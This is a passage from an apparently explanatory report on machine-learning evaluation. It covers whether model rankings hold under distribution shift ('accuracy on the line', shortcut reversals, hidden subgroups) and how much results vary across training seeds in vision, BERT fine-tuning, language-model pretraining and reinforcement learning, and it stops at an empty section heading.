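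The same procedure can estimate how much repairing a fault would help, by running the test with and without that fault. In a twelve-week simulation on the streaming data, the failed match affected many users in week 6, but fixing it would hardly have improved the model, and a wrong conversion of payment types mattered more. In week 12, restoring outdated listening records would have lowered the F1 score.

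These experiments favour the method because Leest and colleagues introduced the faults themselves, and the main tests assumed that every fault had been detected. With four faults at once, the estimates became less accurate as more faults went undetected. The method also missed the sharpest decline in the model's score over the twelve weeks. This decline came in week 8, when the share of users who cancelled nearly doubled, and it occurred even without the added faults. Its cause is unknown, and a company using the method would have learned of it only when the labels arrived 37 days later.

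## Does the model that wins on familiar data also win on shifted data?

Labels from a new site often arrive late or cost too much to collect, so developers usually choose the model with the best in-distribution score and assume it will also be best after the shift. This choice can still be right when every score falls sharply, as long as the models stay in the same order. Experiments on thousands of image classifiers support the assumption for many shifts, but later work has found shifts, and large parts of test sets, on which it fails.

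### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models that differed in design, hyperparameters, amount of data and seed. They measured each model's accuracy on an in-distribution test set and on a shifted one, then plotted each model as a point with one accuracy on each axis. For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line, a pattern researchers now call "accuracy on the line".

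Both axes use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Accuracies of 50%, 84.1% and 97.7% become 0, 1 and 2. The scale stretches the region near 100%, so the distance from 84.1% to 97.7% is the same as the distance from 50% to 84.1%. On ordinary axes the points would generally follow a curve, because accuracy can't rise above 100%.

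The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. At R² = 1 every point would lie on the line.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos, ten classes) | A new collection made in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photos with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | A new collection made in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
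| Satellite images up to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-drawn household objects | Other lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife photos, networks pretrained on ImageNet | Photos from other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos, networks trained from scratch | Photos from other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

These relationships are strong in every row except the last. Models generally lost accuracy under the shift, but by a predictable amount. On CIFAR-10, old methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same line as modern networks, and changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the amount of data moved a model along that line. Earlier theory only limited the gap between the two accuracies, so it allowed models to rank in almost any order after a large shift.

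### Why would the points form a line?

Miller and colleagues offer a simplified model with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. The inputs of each class form a round Gaussian cloud with its centre at yμ and a spread of σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has a probit accuracy of θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖). The shift moves μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and changes the spread to γσ. Substituting these values gives

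Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ)·Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + (β/(γσ))·(θ·Δ/‖θ‖).

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, and the second is the classifier's distance from that line. In a space with d dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed θ, so this distance is of order 1/√d, which is close to zero when d is large. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier with 84.1% accuracy falls to 75.8% and one with 97.7% falls to 91.9%, so the better classifier stays ahead.

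The argument depends on Δ being unrelated to θ. If the shift affects the features that the classifiers rely on, the second term can be large. The clouds must also keep their shape. Miller and colleagues tested this condition by adding noise to the CIFAR-10 photos. When the noise was independent in every pixel, R² was only 0.44. When it had the same covariance as the photos, so that neighbouring pixels tended to change together, R² rose to 0.93. This is good support for one prediction of the model, though real photographs are far from Gaussian clouds.

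### Effective robustness

The line also changes what counts as progress. A new training method that raises shifted accuracy may only have moved the model along the line, as any other improvement would have done. Taori and colleagues, whom Miller and colleagues credit with the idea, therefore measure effective robustness, the model's height above the line:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − Φ(slope · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + offset).

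A model with 84.1% in-distribution accuracy should reach 75.8% after the shift if it falls on the line with slope 0.7 and no offset. If it reaches 80% instead, its effective robustness is 4.2 percentage points.

Pretraining on other data sometimes produces such a gain. Miller and colleagues applied ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10 without further training, and these networks lost less accuracy under the shift than the usual line predicts. Pretrained networks that were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 fell on the usual line. On the wildlife photos, fine-tuned networks followed a separate line.

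Positive effective robustness doesn't make a model worth using. Suppose we take the classifier with accuracies of 97.7% on familiar data and 91.9% on shifted data, and replace half of its answers with coin flips. Its accuracies fall to 73.9% and 71.0%. The line gives a shifted accuracy of 67.3% for a model with 73.9% on familiar data, so the altered classifier has an effective robustness of 3.7 points, while the original has none. Researchers should report both accuracies alongside the difference.

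### Shifts without a line, and lines that slope down

For some shifts, accuracy on familiar data did not reliably predict accuracy on shifted data. On Camelyon17, the WILDS dataset of tissue images from five hospitals, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from the new hospital. The spread remained large after Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs, so differences between random seeds can't fully explain it.

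In such a case the in-distribution score is a poor predictor of the shifted one. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found a negative correlation between the two on the same images. (ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution.) They took ten networks that differed only in their pretraining seed and retrained the last layer of each, using ten further seeds and between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. In nearly all of the ten groups that shared a pretraining seed, models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse at the new hospital, and most of the variation came from the length of training.

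The models' in-distribution accuracies were similar, so Teney and colleagues also trained last layers in sets of 24, penalizing each layer for relying on the same features as the others in its set. The in-distribution accuracy of these models varied much more, and their accuracy at the new hospital rose with it up to a point and then fell.

Earlier studies could easily have missed this. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten groups together, the points formed a vertical band and the downward trends were no longer visible. A study that keeps only the models with top in-distribution scores cannot find one that scores lower in-distribution but is more robust.

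Teney and colleagues found some degree of negative correlation between performance on familiar and shifted data in four of five further datasets. One of these, waterbirds, has an artificial shift, in which each type of bird appears in the test against the backgrounds that went with the other type in training. Another has a natural shift over time, in which a model classifies abstracts of research papers from a different period than its training data. They accept that it is hard to estimate how common such cases are.

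### How a shortcut reverses the order

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that tells cows from camels by the background, because the cows in its training photos stand on grass and the camels on sand. Suppose the background matches the animal in 90% of familiar photos but only 10% of new ones, while judging by the animal's shape is right 80% of the time in both. A model that goes by the background in a share w of the photos, and by shape in the rest, has these accuracies:

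| w | Familiar photos: 80 + 10w | New photos: 80 − 70w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 45% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% |

Each point gained on familiar photos comes with a loss of seven points on the new ones. The ranking reverses once the shortcut becomes less accurate than the feature it replaces, even if the background isn't misleading. If the background matched in 60% of the new photos, accuracy on them would be 80 − 20w, which still falls as w rises. If it matched in 85%, accuracy would be 80 + 5w, and the in-distribution ranking would hold on the new photos too.

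Real models also differ in how well they recognise shapes, which helps on both sets of photos. Across a group of models, accuracy on the two sets tends to be positively correlated if the models differ mainly in this skill, and negatively correlated if they differ mainly in how much they rely on the background. This may be why the correlation can be positive across many designs but negative across different stages of training the same network.

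Teney and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression. In their setting, the target y is a stable signal plus an error ε, and the spurious feature is z = y + αe, where e is noise and α is larger in the shifted data. If ε and e are independent with variance 1, a predictor that uses only the stable signal has a squared error of 1 on both familiar and shifted data. If α = 1 in training, the predictor that uses z as well and fits the training distribution best has an error of 0.5 on familiar data and 0.25 + 0.25α² on shifted data. When α² is above 3 in the shifted data, adding z therefore lowers the error on familiar data but raises it on shifted data, even though z is still positively correlated with y.

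Wrong training labels can have the same effect, as Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. They fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images with an artificial link between the label and the region. When they corrupted each label with a probability of 50% and the networks memorised all the corrupted labels, in-distribution and shifted accuracy were negatively correlated. The correlation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker for networks that had not fully memorised the corrupted labels, for example because training stopped early.

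A wrong label doesn't fit the real signal, so a network can memorise it only by using irrelevant features. These features do little harm while they vary as they did in training, but a shift that pushes them against the classifier's weights changes many of its predictions. The Gaussian model excludes this case by making Δ independent of θ. In a simulation by Sanyal and colleagues with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones, larger training sets with wrong labels raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy on shifted data, because there were more wrong labels to memorise.

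With clean labels, their satellite networks still showed a positive correlation despite the shortcut, but the regression result can hold even when every label is correct. The two findings are compatible if the networks with clean labels differed more in general skill than in how much they used the shortcut, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

### Do benchmarks contain harmful shortcuts?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most benchmarks lack the shifts that would expose harmful shortcuts, whereas some researchers took the many straight lines as evidence that such shortcuts are rare. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on a shortcut, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier paper, *On Domain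 Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes such a shift as one that reverses the link between shortcut and label or makes it much noisier. The link reverses in the cow example and becomes much noisier in the regression example.

Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed the line. If they are right, these datasets are poor tests of methods that remove shortcuts, because ordinary training already does well on them. That would help explain why such methods have rarely beaten ordinary training in published comparisons. They suggest finding better tests by looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that change the shortcuts in the data.

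Despite this argument, a developer who expects a similar shift can still use a benchmark with a clear line to choose a model. The lack of a line doesn't prove that a benchmark tests for shortcuts, since independent pixel noise weakened the line on CIFAR-10 without changing the link between a shortcut and the label.

### A reversal hidden inside the average

A line over a whole test set can also conceal a reversal within it. Take three models and a shifted test in which 75% of the cases belong to group A and 25% to group B:

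| | In-distribution | Group A | Group B | Whole shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 72% | 60% | 69% |
| Model 2 | 85% | 71% | 75% | 72% |
| Model 3 | 90% | 70% | 90% | 75% |

Accuracy on the whole test rises with in-distribution accuracy, although the models rank in the opposite order on group A, which makes up three quarters of the cases. Group B determines the overall trend because the models differ much more on it. Correlation doesn't measure the size of the differences between models. In group A it is close to −1, but choosing the wrong model lowers accuracy by only two points.

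Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups in existing benchmarks. Their method, OODSelect, records which shifted cases each model gets right and gives every case j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1. It then adjusts the weights to minimise

corr(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the weighted cases) + λ·(S − Σsⱼ)²,

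where S is the desired number of cases and λ sets how strictly the search keeps to it.

In one benchmark, models trained on wildlife photos from three camera locations had to identify animals at a fourth. The correlation between the models' accuracy on familiar photos and their accuracy on new ones was 0.89 over all the new photos and −0.77 on a selected 1,000, about 16% of them. For chest X-rays from a hospital system not used in training, the correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 images and −0.60 on a selected 55,000. In a set of 3,929 sketches, the largest group with a correlation of −0.3 or lower had 250 sketches.

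A search over so many cases could find a negative correlation by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues measured the final correlations on models not used in the search. For the X-rays, the result held even when these models came from different families of network. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random groups of cases and was near zero on the cases that models most often got wrong, so OODSelect wasn't simply collecting hard cases.

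These checks used new models but the same images. It is less clear what the selected images have in common. The X-ray group had a slightly higher share of patients labeled with miscellaneous conditions of the lung lining (68% against 61%). The reversal also depends on the models, since vision-language models not trained specifically for these tasks generally had strong positive correlations on the selected cases. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating this as robustness, because both parts of the data may have been equally new or equally familiar to those models.

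### Measuring a change in the ranking

The usual correlation depends on the scores themselves. Kendall's rank correlation depends only on their order, which is what matters when choosing a model. It compares every pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs.

Seven models form 7 × 6/2 = 21 pairs. If three pairs are reversed on the shifted data, τ = (18 − 3)/21 = 0.71, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The best model may have fallen to fourth place, or three pairs of neighbours may have swapped places lower in the ranking. τ is the same in both cases, so a developer should also check where the winner ranks on the shifted data.

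Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, used τ to separate a rise in error from a change in the ranking. They compared traffic forecasts from two pretrained models that they left unchanged (Chronos-2 and TimesFM), three neural networks trained on local data and two simple statistical methods. On a group of sensors set apart from the rest of the Los Angeles network, the errors of Chronos-2 and TimesFM were 19% and 21% higher than on the other sensors, but the ranking of all seven models stayed the same (τ = 1). The training data for the three local networks included these sensors, so the location was not new to every model.

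On weekends in San Diego, by contrast, Chronos-2's error was 29% higher than on weekdays and TimesFM's was 8% higher. Among six models, 5 of the 15 pairs switched order, so τ fell to 0.33. Chronos-2 dropped from second place to fifth, behind a plain historical average. When Bishi and colleagues resampled the days, the 95% interval for τ ran from 0.20 to 0.47, so a few unusual days are unlikely to explain the change.

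Graph WaveNet, a local network, was the best of the six models both on weekdays and at weekends, so a city that could train its own network would have chosen correctly from weekday results. But a city choosing only between Chronos-2, TimesFM and the historical average would have picked Chronos-2, which was the worst of the three at weekends.

The size of the shift did not predict the new ranking. Weekends were the mildest of the three San Diego shifts that Bishi and colleagues tested, as measured by comparing the distributions of raw sensor readings. The new ranking more likely came from differences in training data. The local networks had trained on both weekdays and weekends, and when Bishi and colleagues retrained Graph WaveNet on weekdays only, its average weekend error rose from 16.2 to 24.7 vehicles per 15 minutes.

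### When is the in-distribution ranking enough?

Relying on an in-distribution ranking is best justified when an earlier test on a similar shift, using models of the same kind trained on the same data, found that models' scores on familiar and shifted data fell along a clear line. A line found with other models is weaker evidence. *BenchScope* (2026), which compares language-model benchmarks with each other, found significant negative correlations for 6 of 15 pairs of benchmarks among 188 selected models, but all 15 correlations were positive in the full population. This shows how much the choice of models can matter, although these pairs did not compare familiar data with shifted data.

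The candidates' scores on familiar data must also be far enough apart. Suppose the shifted accuracies of a group of models have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale and R² is 0.99. The typical distance from the line is then √0.01 × 0.5 = 0.05, or about 1.4 points for a model with 80% accuracy. Two models whose predicted shifted accuracies differ by one point could easily rank in either order. The satellite-image models that Li and colleagues compared, for example, were nearly tied on familiar data but not on later images. Runs of one pipeline with different seeds are often even closer, and their scores on familiar data only weakly predict their scores on shifted data.

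A known shortcut or many wrong labels in the training data is a reason to test on shifted data, even if earlier models' in-distribution and shifted scores fell along a line. So is a group of users whose results matter separately, because the line may not hold for them. The test should include some earlier checkpoints and models with slightly lower in-distribution scores, since testing only the in-distribution winner can't show whether another model does better on the shifted data. A few hundred labelled cases from the new site are enough to detect differences as large as those on Camelyon17, but not a gap of one or two points.

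## How much do results change when only the training seed changes?

When two models' scores differ, part of the difference may come from the training seed rather than the pipeline. Retraining a standard image classifier with another seed usually changes its accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point. In reinforcement learning, changing the seed can determine whether the system learns its task.

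### What the seed changes

A training seed sets the initial weights, the data order, dropout and data augmentation (random changes to the examples, such as flipping or shifting a photo). We might expect each source to add its own share of the variation in results, so fixing the data order would remove some of it.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained networks on the small photos of CIFAR-10, using separate seeds for initial weights, data order and augmentation. After one pass through the data, varying a single source gave 25–40% less variance in accuracy than varying all three. After 64 passes the difference had almost disappeared, with a standard deviation of 0.158 percentage points when only the initial weights varied and 0.160 when all three did.

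Any one source of randomness is enough to change the results because training magnifies tiny differences. Jordan multiplied a single weight by 1.001 at the start of training and changed nothing else. After 128 passes through the training data, the altered network and the original disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for two networks trained with different seeds. Changing the numerical precision of the first training step had a similar effect.

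Runs can also differ when the seed is fixed. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many units working in parallel, and the order in which it combines their results can vary. Because computers round after each addition, a different order can change the last digits, and training can then magnify that difference. Software can enforce a fixed order, though this often slows training. Even then, a fixed seed only makes a run repeatable, and its result may not be typical of runs with other seeds.

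### A scan of 10,000 seeds

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained one small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds, for about 30 seconds each. The average accuracy was 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, but the worst seed reached 89.01% and the best 90.83%. Computer-vision researchers widely treated a difference that large as a real improvement. In 500 longer runs, the average was higher, but the spread remained. Accuracy levelled off after about 25 passes through the training data, and the gap between the best and worst runs then stopped narrowing.

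If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the best and worst seeds is about 7.7 standard deviations for 10,000 runs and 4.5 for 50. Picard's CIFAR-10 result fits this, and so does a second experiment, which fine-tuned three pretrained networks on ImageNet with 50 seeds each. In that experiment, the standard deviations were about 0.1 points and the gaps were 0.37 to 0.46 points. With 10,000 seeds, the ImageNet gap would probably have been nearer 0.8 points.

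Picard's main worry still applies, even though these networks are old and their CIFAR-10 accuracy roughly matched 2016 levels. A team that keeps adjusting its model, retrains it each time and reports the best score is trying out seeds without meaning to. Thousands of teams submitting to the same conferences do this collectively, and reviewers tend to favour the highest scores.

Picard also concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. The scan can't establish this, because it scored every seed on the same images.

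### Does a lucky seed give a better model?

Jordan trained a CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times, changing only the seed, with 64 passes through the training data each time. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The top quarter of runs on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. A developer who kept retraining until the test score looked good would have gained almost nothing on new images.

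Networks can differ on a test and still be equally good because they make different mistakes. Nearly every run gets the easy images right, while other images could go either way. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong. If mistakes on different images are independent, each run is like flipping one biased coin per image, and the variance of the test score is

(1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

For these runs, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. The independence also shows up in individual pairs of images. In one pair, 36.2% of the networks got the first image right and 60.7% got the second. If the two were independent, 21.97% would get both right, and 21.83% did.

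Images that every run gets right or every run gets wrong add nothing to the sum, so the result is smaller than the usual standard error √(a(1 − a)/n), which is 0.23 points here. The usual formula estimates how much accuracy would vary across new sets of test images, so it overstates how much accuracy varies between seeds on the same images.

The small excess of 0.149 over 0.145 contains the real differences in quality. The variance of a test score has two parts. One comes from variation on each image separately, and it shrinks as the test gets larger. The other comes from covariance between images, the tendency of a run that does well on one image to do well on others too. It doesn't shrink, because a network that is really better will also do better on new images. Jordan therefore estimates the variance in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on the whole population of similar images, by subtracting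 the first part:

true variance ≈ n/(n − 1) · [variance of the test score − (1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)].

The resulting true standard deviation is 0.033 points, compared with 0.149 points on the 10,000-image test set, so the true variance is about a twentieth of the test-set variance. With a million test images, the standard deviation of the test score would fall to about 0.036 points.

For tasks with two classes, one run can be enough to predict the spread. Suppose a share q of the runs label an image positive. Networks trained this way tend to be calibrated as a group, which means that among images with the same q, a share q really are positive. The average error rate on those images is then 2q(1 − q), while the variance on each image is q(1 − q), exactly half as much. Averaged over the test set, the variance of the score is about

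error rate / (2n).

At a 5% error rate on 10,000 images, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points between runs. Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks, made by splitting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in different ways, and found an R² of 0.996 between prediction and result. The formula leaves out real differences between runs, so it works only when training is stable.

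### When the differences are real

Jordan found two exceptions to the rule that the training seed hardly affects true accuracy. One is unstable training. The examples here come from fine-tuning two sizes of BERT, a 2018 language model, 1,000 times each on MRPC, a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. All figures are standard deviations in percentage points.

| Training | Test score | Estimated true accuracy |
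|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10, stopped after 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet | 0.118 | 0.034 |
| BERT-Base on MRPC | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-Large on MRPC | 2.24 | 2.08 |

For BERT-Base, only about 7% of the variance in test scores reflects real differences between the trained models. Choosing the 15% of seeds with the best validation scores (scores on held-out data used to choose between models) raised the test score by just 0.09 points. For BERT-Large, about 86% of the variance reflects real differences, so it makes sense to train several times and keep the best model.

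The spread of scores on a test set can also understate a change in stability. When Jordan doubled the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) from its best value on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the test score rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, while the estimated true variance rose fivefold.

The other exception is distribution shift. Jordan tested 1,000 identically configured ImageNet networks on several other datasets. The standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on ImageNet itself and 0.071 on a new dataset made in the same way. It was 0.179 on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual poses and rooms, and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings. With a standard deviation of 0.257, a set of 50 runs will typically include two that differ by more than a point on drawings, even though they are almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs.

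A seed that did well on one shifted collection rarely did better than other seeds on another. Accuracy on drawings was almost unrelated to accuracy on ObjectNet (R² = 0.001). The strongest correlation (R² = 0.14) was between two collections that both contain many sketch-like images. A developer who wants a run that is accurate on drawings therefore has to test the runs on drawings. It isn't known why shifts have this effect, but one theory that fits the results is that a network's initial weights affect its behaviour more on inputs unlike any of its training data.

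### BERT fine-tuning and failed runs

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) also fine-tuned BERT-Large, 2,100 times across four language tasks. Each run started from the same pretrained weights. The seeds controlled only the data order and the initial weights of the new final layer, which holds 0.0006% of the model's parameters. The team used separate seeds for the two and ran every combination, which came to 25 × 25 = 625 runs on each of the three smaller datasets.

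Both sources contributed about equally to the spread, and fixing either one removed little of it. In RTE, which has 2,500 training examples, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The standard deviation on this task was 6.9 points overall and 6.6 to 6.7 with one source fixed. This agrees with what Jordan later found for long training on images. On the largest dataset, with 67,000 training examples, the overall standard deviation was only 0.28 points.

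Much of the spread on the small datasets came from runs that failed. On RTE and MRPC, the scores had two peaks, one for runs that learned the task and one for runs that did little better than always giving the most common answer.

Picking the best of 625 runs gave the old model a validation accuracy of 77.3% on RTE, compared with about 70% in earlier reports. Some of this gain is real, because a successful run produces a better model than a failed one. But the RTE validation set has only 277 examples, so part of the best run's score must be due to luck on those examples.

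Dodge and colleagues also report that some seeds are consistently better than others. They compared the best and worst seeds for each source of randomness on each dataset and found a significant difference in all eight cases. However, they picked these seeds using the same scores they then tested. With 25 seeds there are 300 pairs, and after a Bonferroni correction for all of them, only two of the eight differences remain significant. Better evidence comes from one set of initial weights that ranked first on two datasets, second on another and third on the last. Chance would rarely produce such consistently high rankings, although the team noticed them only after seeing the results.

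### Pretraining language models

Repeating a training run takes little compute for a CIFAR-10 network but a great deal for a large language model. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released Pythia, a family of language models with up to 12 billion parameters, designed for research on training. They didn't repeat their runs with other seeds because they estimated that training with 25 seeds would cost about $10 million. The 12-billion-parameter model took 72,300 GPU-hours, about 28 times as many as the 410-million-parameter model.

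van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, later repeated the training for five small sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, to give ten seeds at each size. The seeds changed both the initial weights and the data order. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly similar across seeds, and larger models did better whichever seed they had. The individual answers agreed less well. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was only about 0.5 between seeds.

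Two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest model size. In each, the training loss spiked and accuracy dropped suddenly. Two failures in the ten runs at that size are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely (the 95% Wilson interval is about 6% to 51%). They also don't show that larger models fail more often, because only five sizes were tested and the other four had no outliers.

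Detecting bad runs early would save a lot of computing time. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised each run's weights as a sequence of phases, and the two bad runs left the usual sequence long before their accuracy fell. But a run's final score couldn't be predicted until at least step 120,000 of 143,000, so stopping the bad runs then would have saved little. The result is also based on ten runs, and most of the variation came from the two outliers.

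### Why one run diverges and another does not

Bad data can make such failures more common. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) inserted random tokens (words or pieces of words) into clean training text and trained language models of 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters on it. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its lowest value so far for at least 600 steps in a row. Because the outcome varied between runs, they used 20 seeds for each setting and reported the share that diverged.

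Four runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model show why one run isn't enough. All had 15% inserted noise and differed only in the seed. Two diverged, one trained smoothly, and one had loss spikes but recovered. A team that trained only one could have concluded either that the noise was harmless or that it ruined the model.

More noise led to more divergence, and depth mattered much more than width. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 3 of 20 runs (15%) when only 5% of the tokens were noise. No run on clean text diverged at any size. For a single size, zero divergences in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, so the comparison with 3 of 20 is weak on its own, and the evidence comes from the trend across many settings. These experiments also used the most harmful noise the team had found, random tokens drawn from a set of only five, so ordinary web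 text may be much less likely to cause divergence.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the largest attention logit was a warning sign of divergence by step 1,000, when the earliest divergence occurred. An attention logit is a raw score that helps determine how much weight the model gives to each earlier token. On noisy data, some runs diverged in the settings where the largest logit passed about 1,800. A high value marks a setting as risky, but it doesn't mean that a particular run will fail.

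Wrong labels in fine-tuning can also produce results that are hard to interpret without repeated runs. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports scores for Llama-2, a model from 2023, after fine-tuning on data with deliberately wrong labels:

| Share of wrong labels | Sentiment classification (accuracy) | Question answering (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 85.7 |
| 20% | 91.6 | 79.0 |
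| 30% | 95.1 | 52.2 |
| 40% | 85.1 | 73.9 |

A sentiment classifier improved when 30% of its labels were replaced with wrong ones, and question answering recovered by more than 20 points when still more answers were wrong. The wrong labels are unlikely to have caused these gains, and variation between runs probably explains at least part of them. The team trained the sentiment model with three extra seeds, but only at 40% wrong labels, so the rest of the table can't separate the effect of the labels from chance.

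### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Its actions determine what data it sees next, so a small early difference can make two runs diverge. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Tanaka and Mahmood measured how much results varied between runs on 59 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk. They ran two common algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times on each task and scored each run by its average reward over all of training.

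Only about 32% of the resulting distributions were compatible with a normal distribution. The others were lopsided or had two peaks. On a task that requires swinging a pendulum upright, 30% of PPO's runs failed and scored around 0. None of these failed runs fell within one standard deviation of the mean.

Suppose 70 runs score 800 and 30 score 0. The mean is 560 and the standard deviation is 367, so the range within one standard deviation of the mean is about 190 to 930, which leaves out every failure. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is 0 to 800, which includes both groups. Tanaka and Mahmood therefore recommend using the percentile range and dividing it by the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores on the task (or observed scores, if the limits are unknown) so that tasks can be compared.

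By this measure, the average spread was 29% for PPO and 20% for SAC. It was 12% for TD-MPC, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, and 18% for its successor, TD-MPC2. In the team's experiments with supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, the spread never exceeded 5%. A much better average score doesn't necessarily bring a much smaller spread. On five Atari games, Rainbow scored far higher than the older DQN, but its spread was 14%, compared with 17% for DQN.

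The averages for the four control algorithms cover only 21 of the 48 tasks on which all four were run. Tanaka and Mahmood left out tasks where at least one algorithm's 95th-percentile run scored below 200 out of 1,000, because scores vary very little when every run fails. For the same reason, the range should always appear next to the median.

Percentile ranges have other weaknesses. With five runs, the 5th percentile is close to the worst result. A failure that affects 4% of runs can leave the 5th and 95th percentiles unchanged, and the range alone doesn't show whether results form two peaks or spread evenly. Plotting every run avoids the last two problems. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend drawing all the learning curves and highlighting the ones at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

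### Small, large and two-peaked variance

Training-run variance is small when a standard network trains for long enough on plenty of clean data and the test resembles that data. For the image classifiers above, the standard deviation was about 0.1 to 0.2 points. Where Jordan isolated the real differences between runs, their standard deviation was only about 0.03 points. Small language models also had similar average scores across seeds, apart from the two outliers. Stopping training early and distribution shift both increase the variance, although the standard deviations in true accuracy on Jordan's shifted collections were still below 0.3 points.

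Results across seeds have two peaks when some runs fail to learn. This happened on some reinforcement-learning tasks and when BERT-Large was fine-tuned on a few thousand examples. Pretraining runs split the same way when some diverge. The three MATH-500 scores mentioned earlier might be another example, but three runs are too few to tell.

In these settings, the failure rate and the typical score of a successful run are more informative than the mean. A small set of runs can easily include no failures. Three runs will all succeed about a third of the time if the failure rate is 30%, and 20 runs will all succeed 36% of the time if it is 5%.

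## When does a difference between two training methods survive the noise?

Researchers have reversed conclusions about training methods after repeating the runs or tuning every method equally. The more scores vary between runs, the larger a difference must be to count as evidence, and the more runs it takes to detect a difference of a given size.

### Conclusions that changed on repetition

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), although both came from the same method. The paper shows only one of the 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so it doesn't establish how often such a difference would appear.

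Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, reran two programs that find names in text. The programs' developers had reported F1 scores of 91.21 and 90.94. Over many seeds, the median scores were 90.64 for the first program and 90.81 for the second, so the order reversed. Each program's best and worst seeds were about a point apart, several times the reported difference between the programs.

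A significance test on the scores of two trained models can show that one model is better without showing that its training method is better. In a 2018 follow-up, Reimers and Gurevych trained two models by the same method and tested whether their scores on one test set differed. On a standard set of news text, up to 26% of such comparisons were significant at the 5% level. The differences between the models were often real, even though the method was identical. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists this result as strong evidence against reporting a single run.

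Unequal tuning can mislead in the same way, and more seeds don't correct it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods for training models that work on data from new sources, giving each method the same number of randomly drawn hyperparameter settings. None of the specialised methods beat ordinary training by more than a point on average. Much of the progress reported earlier probably came from better tuning or newer networks. Bouthillier and colleagues cite similar reversals in recommender systems, network pruning and metric learning (training a model to judge how similar two items are).

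### Two cases from 2026

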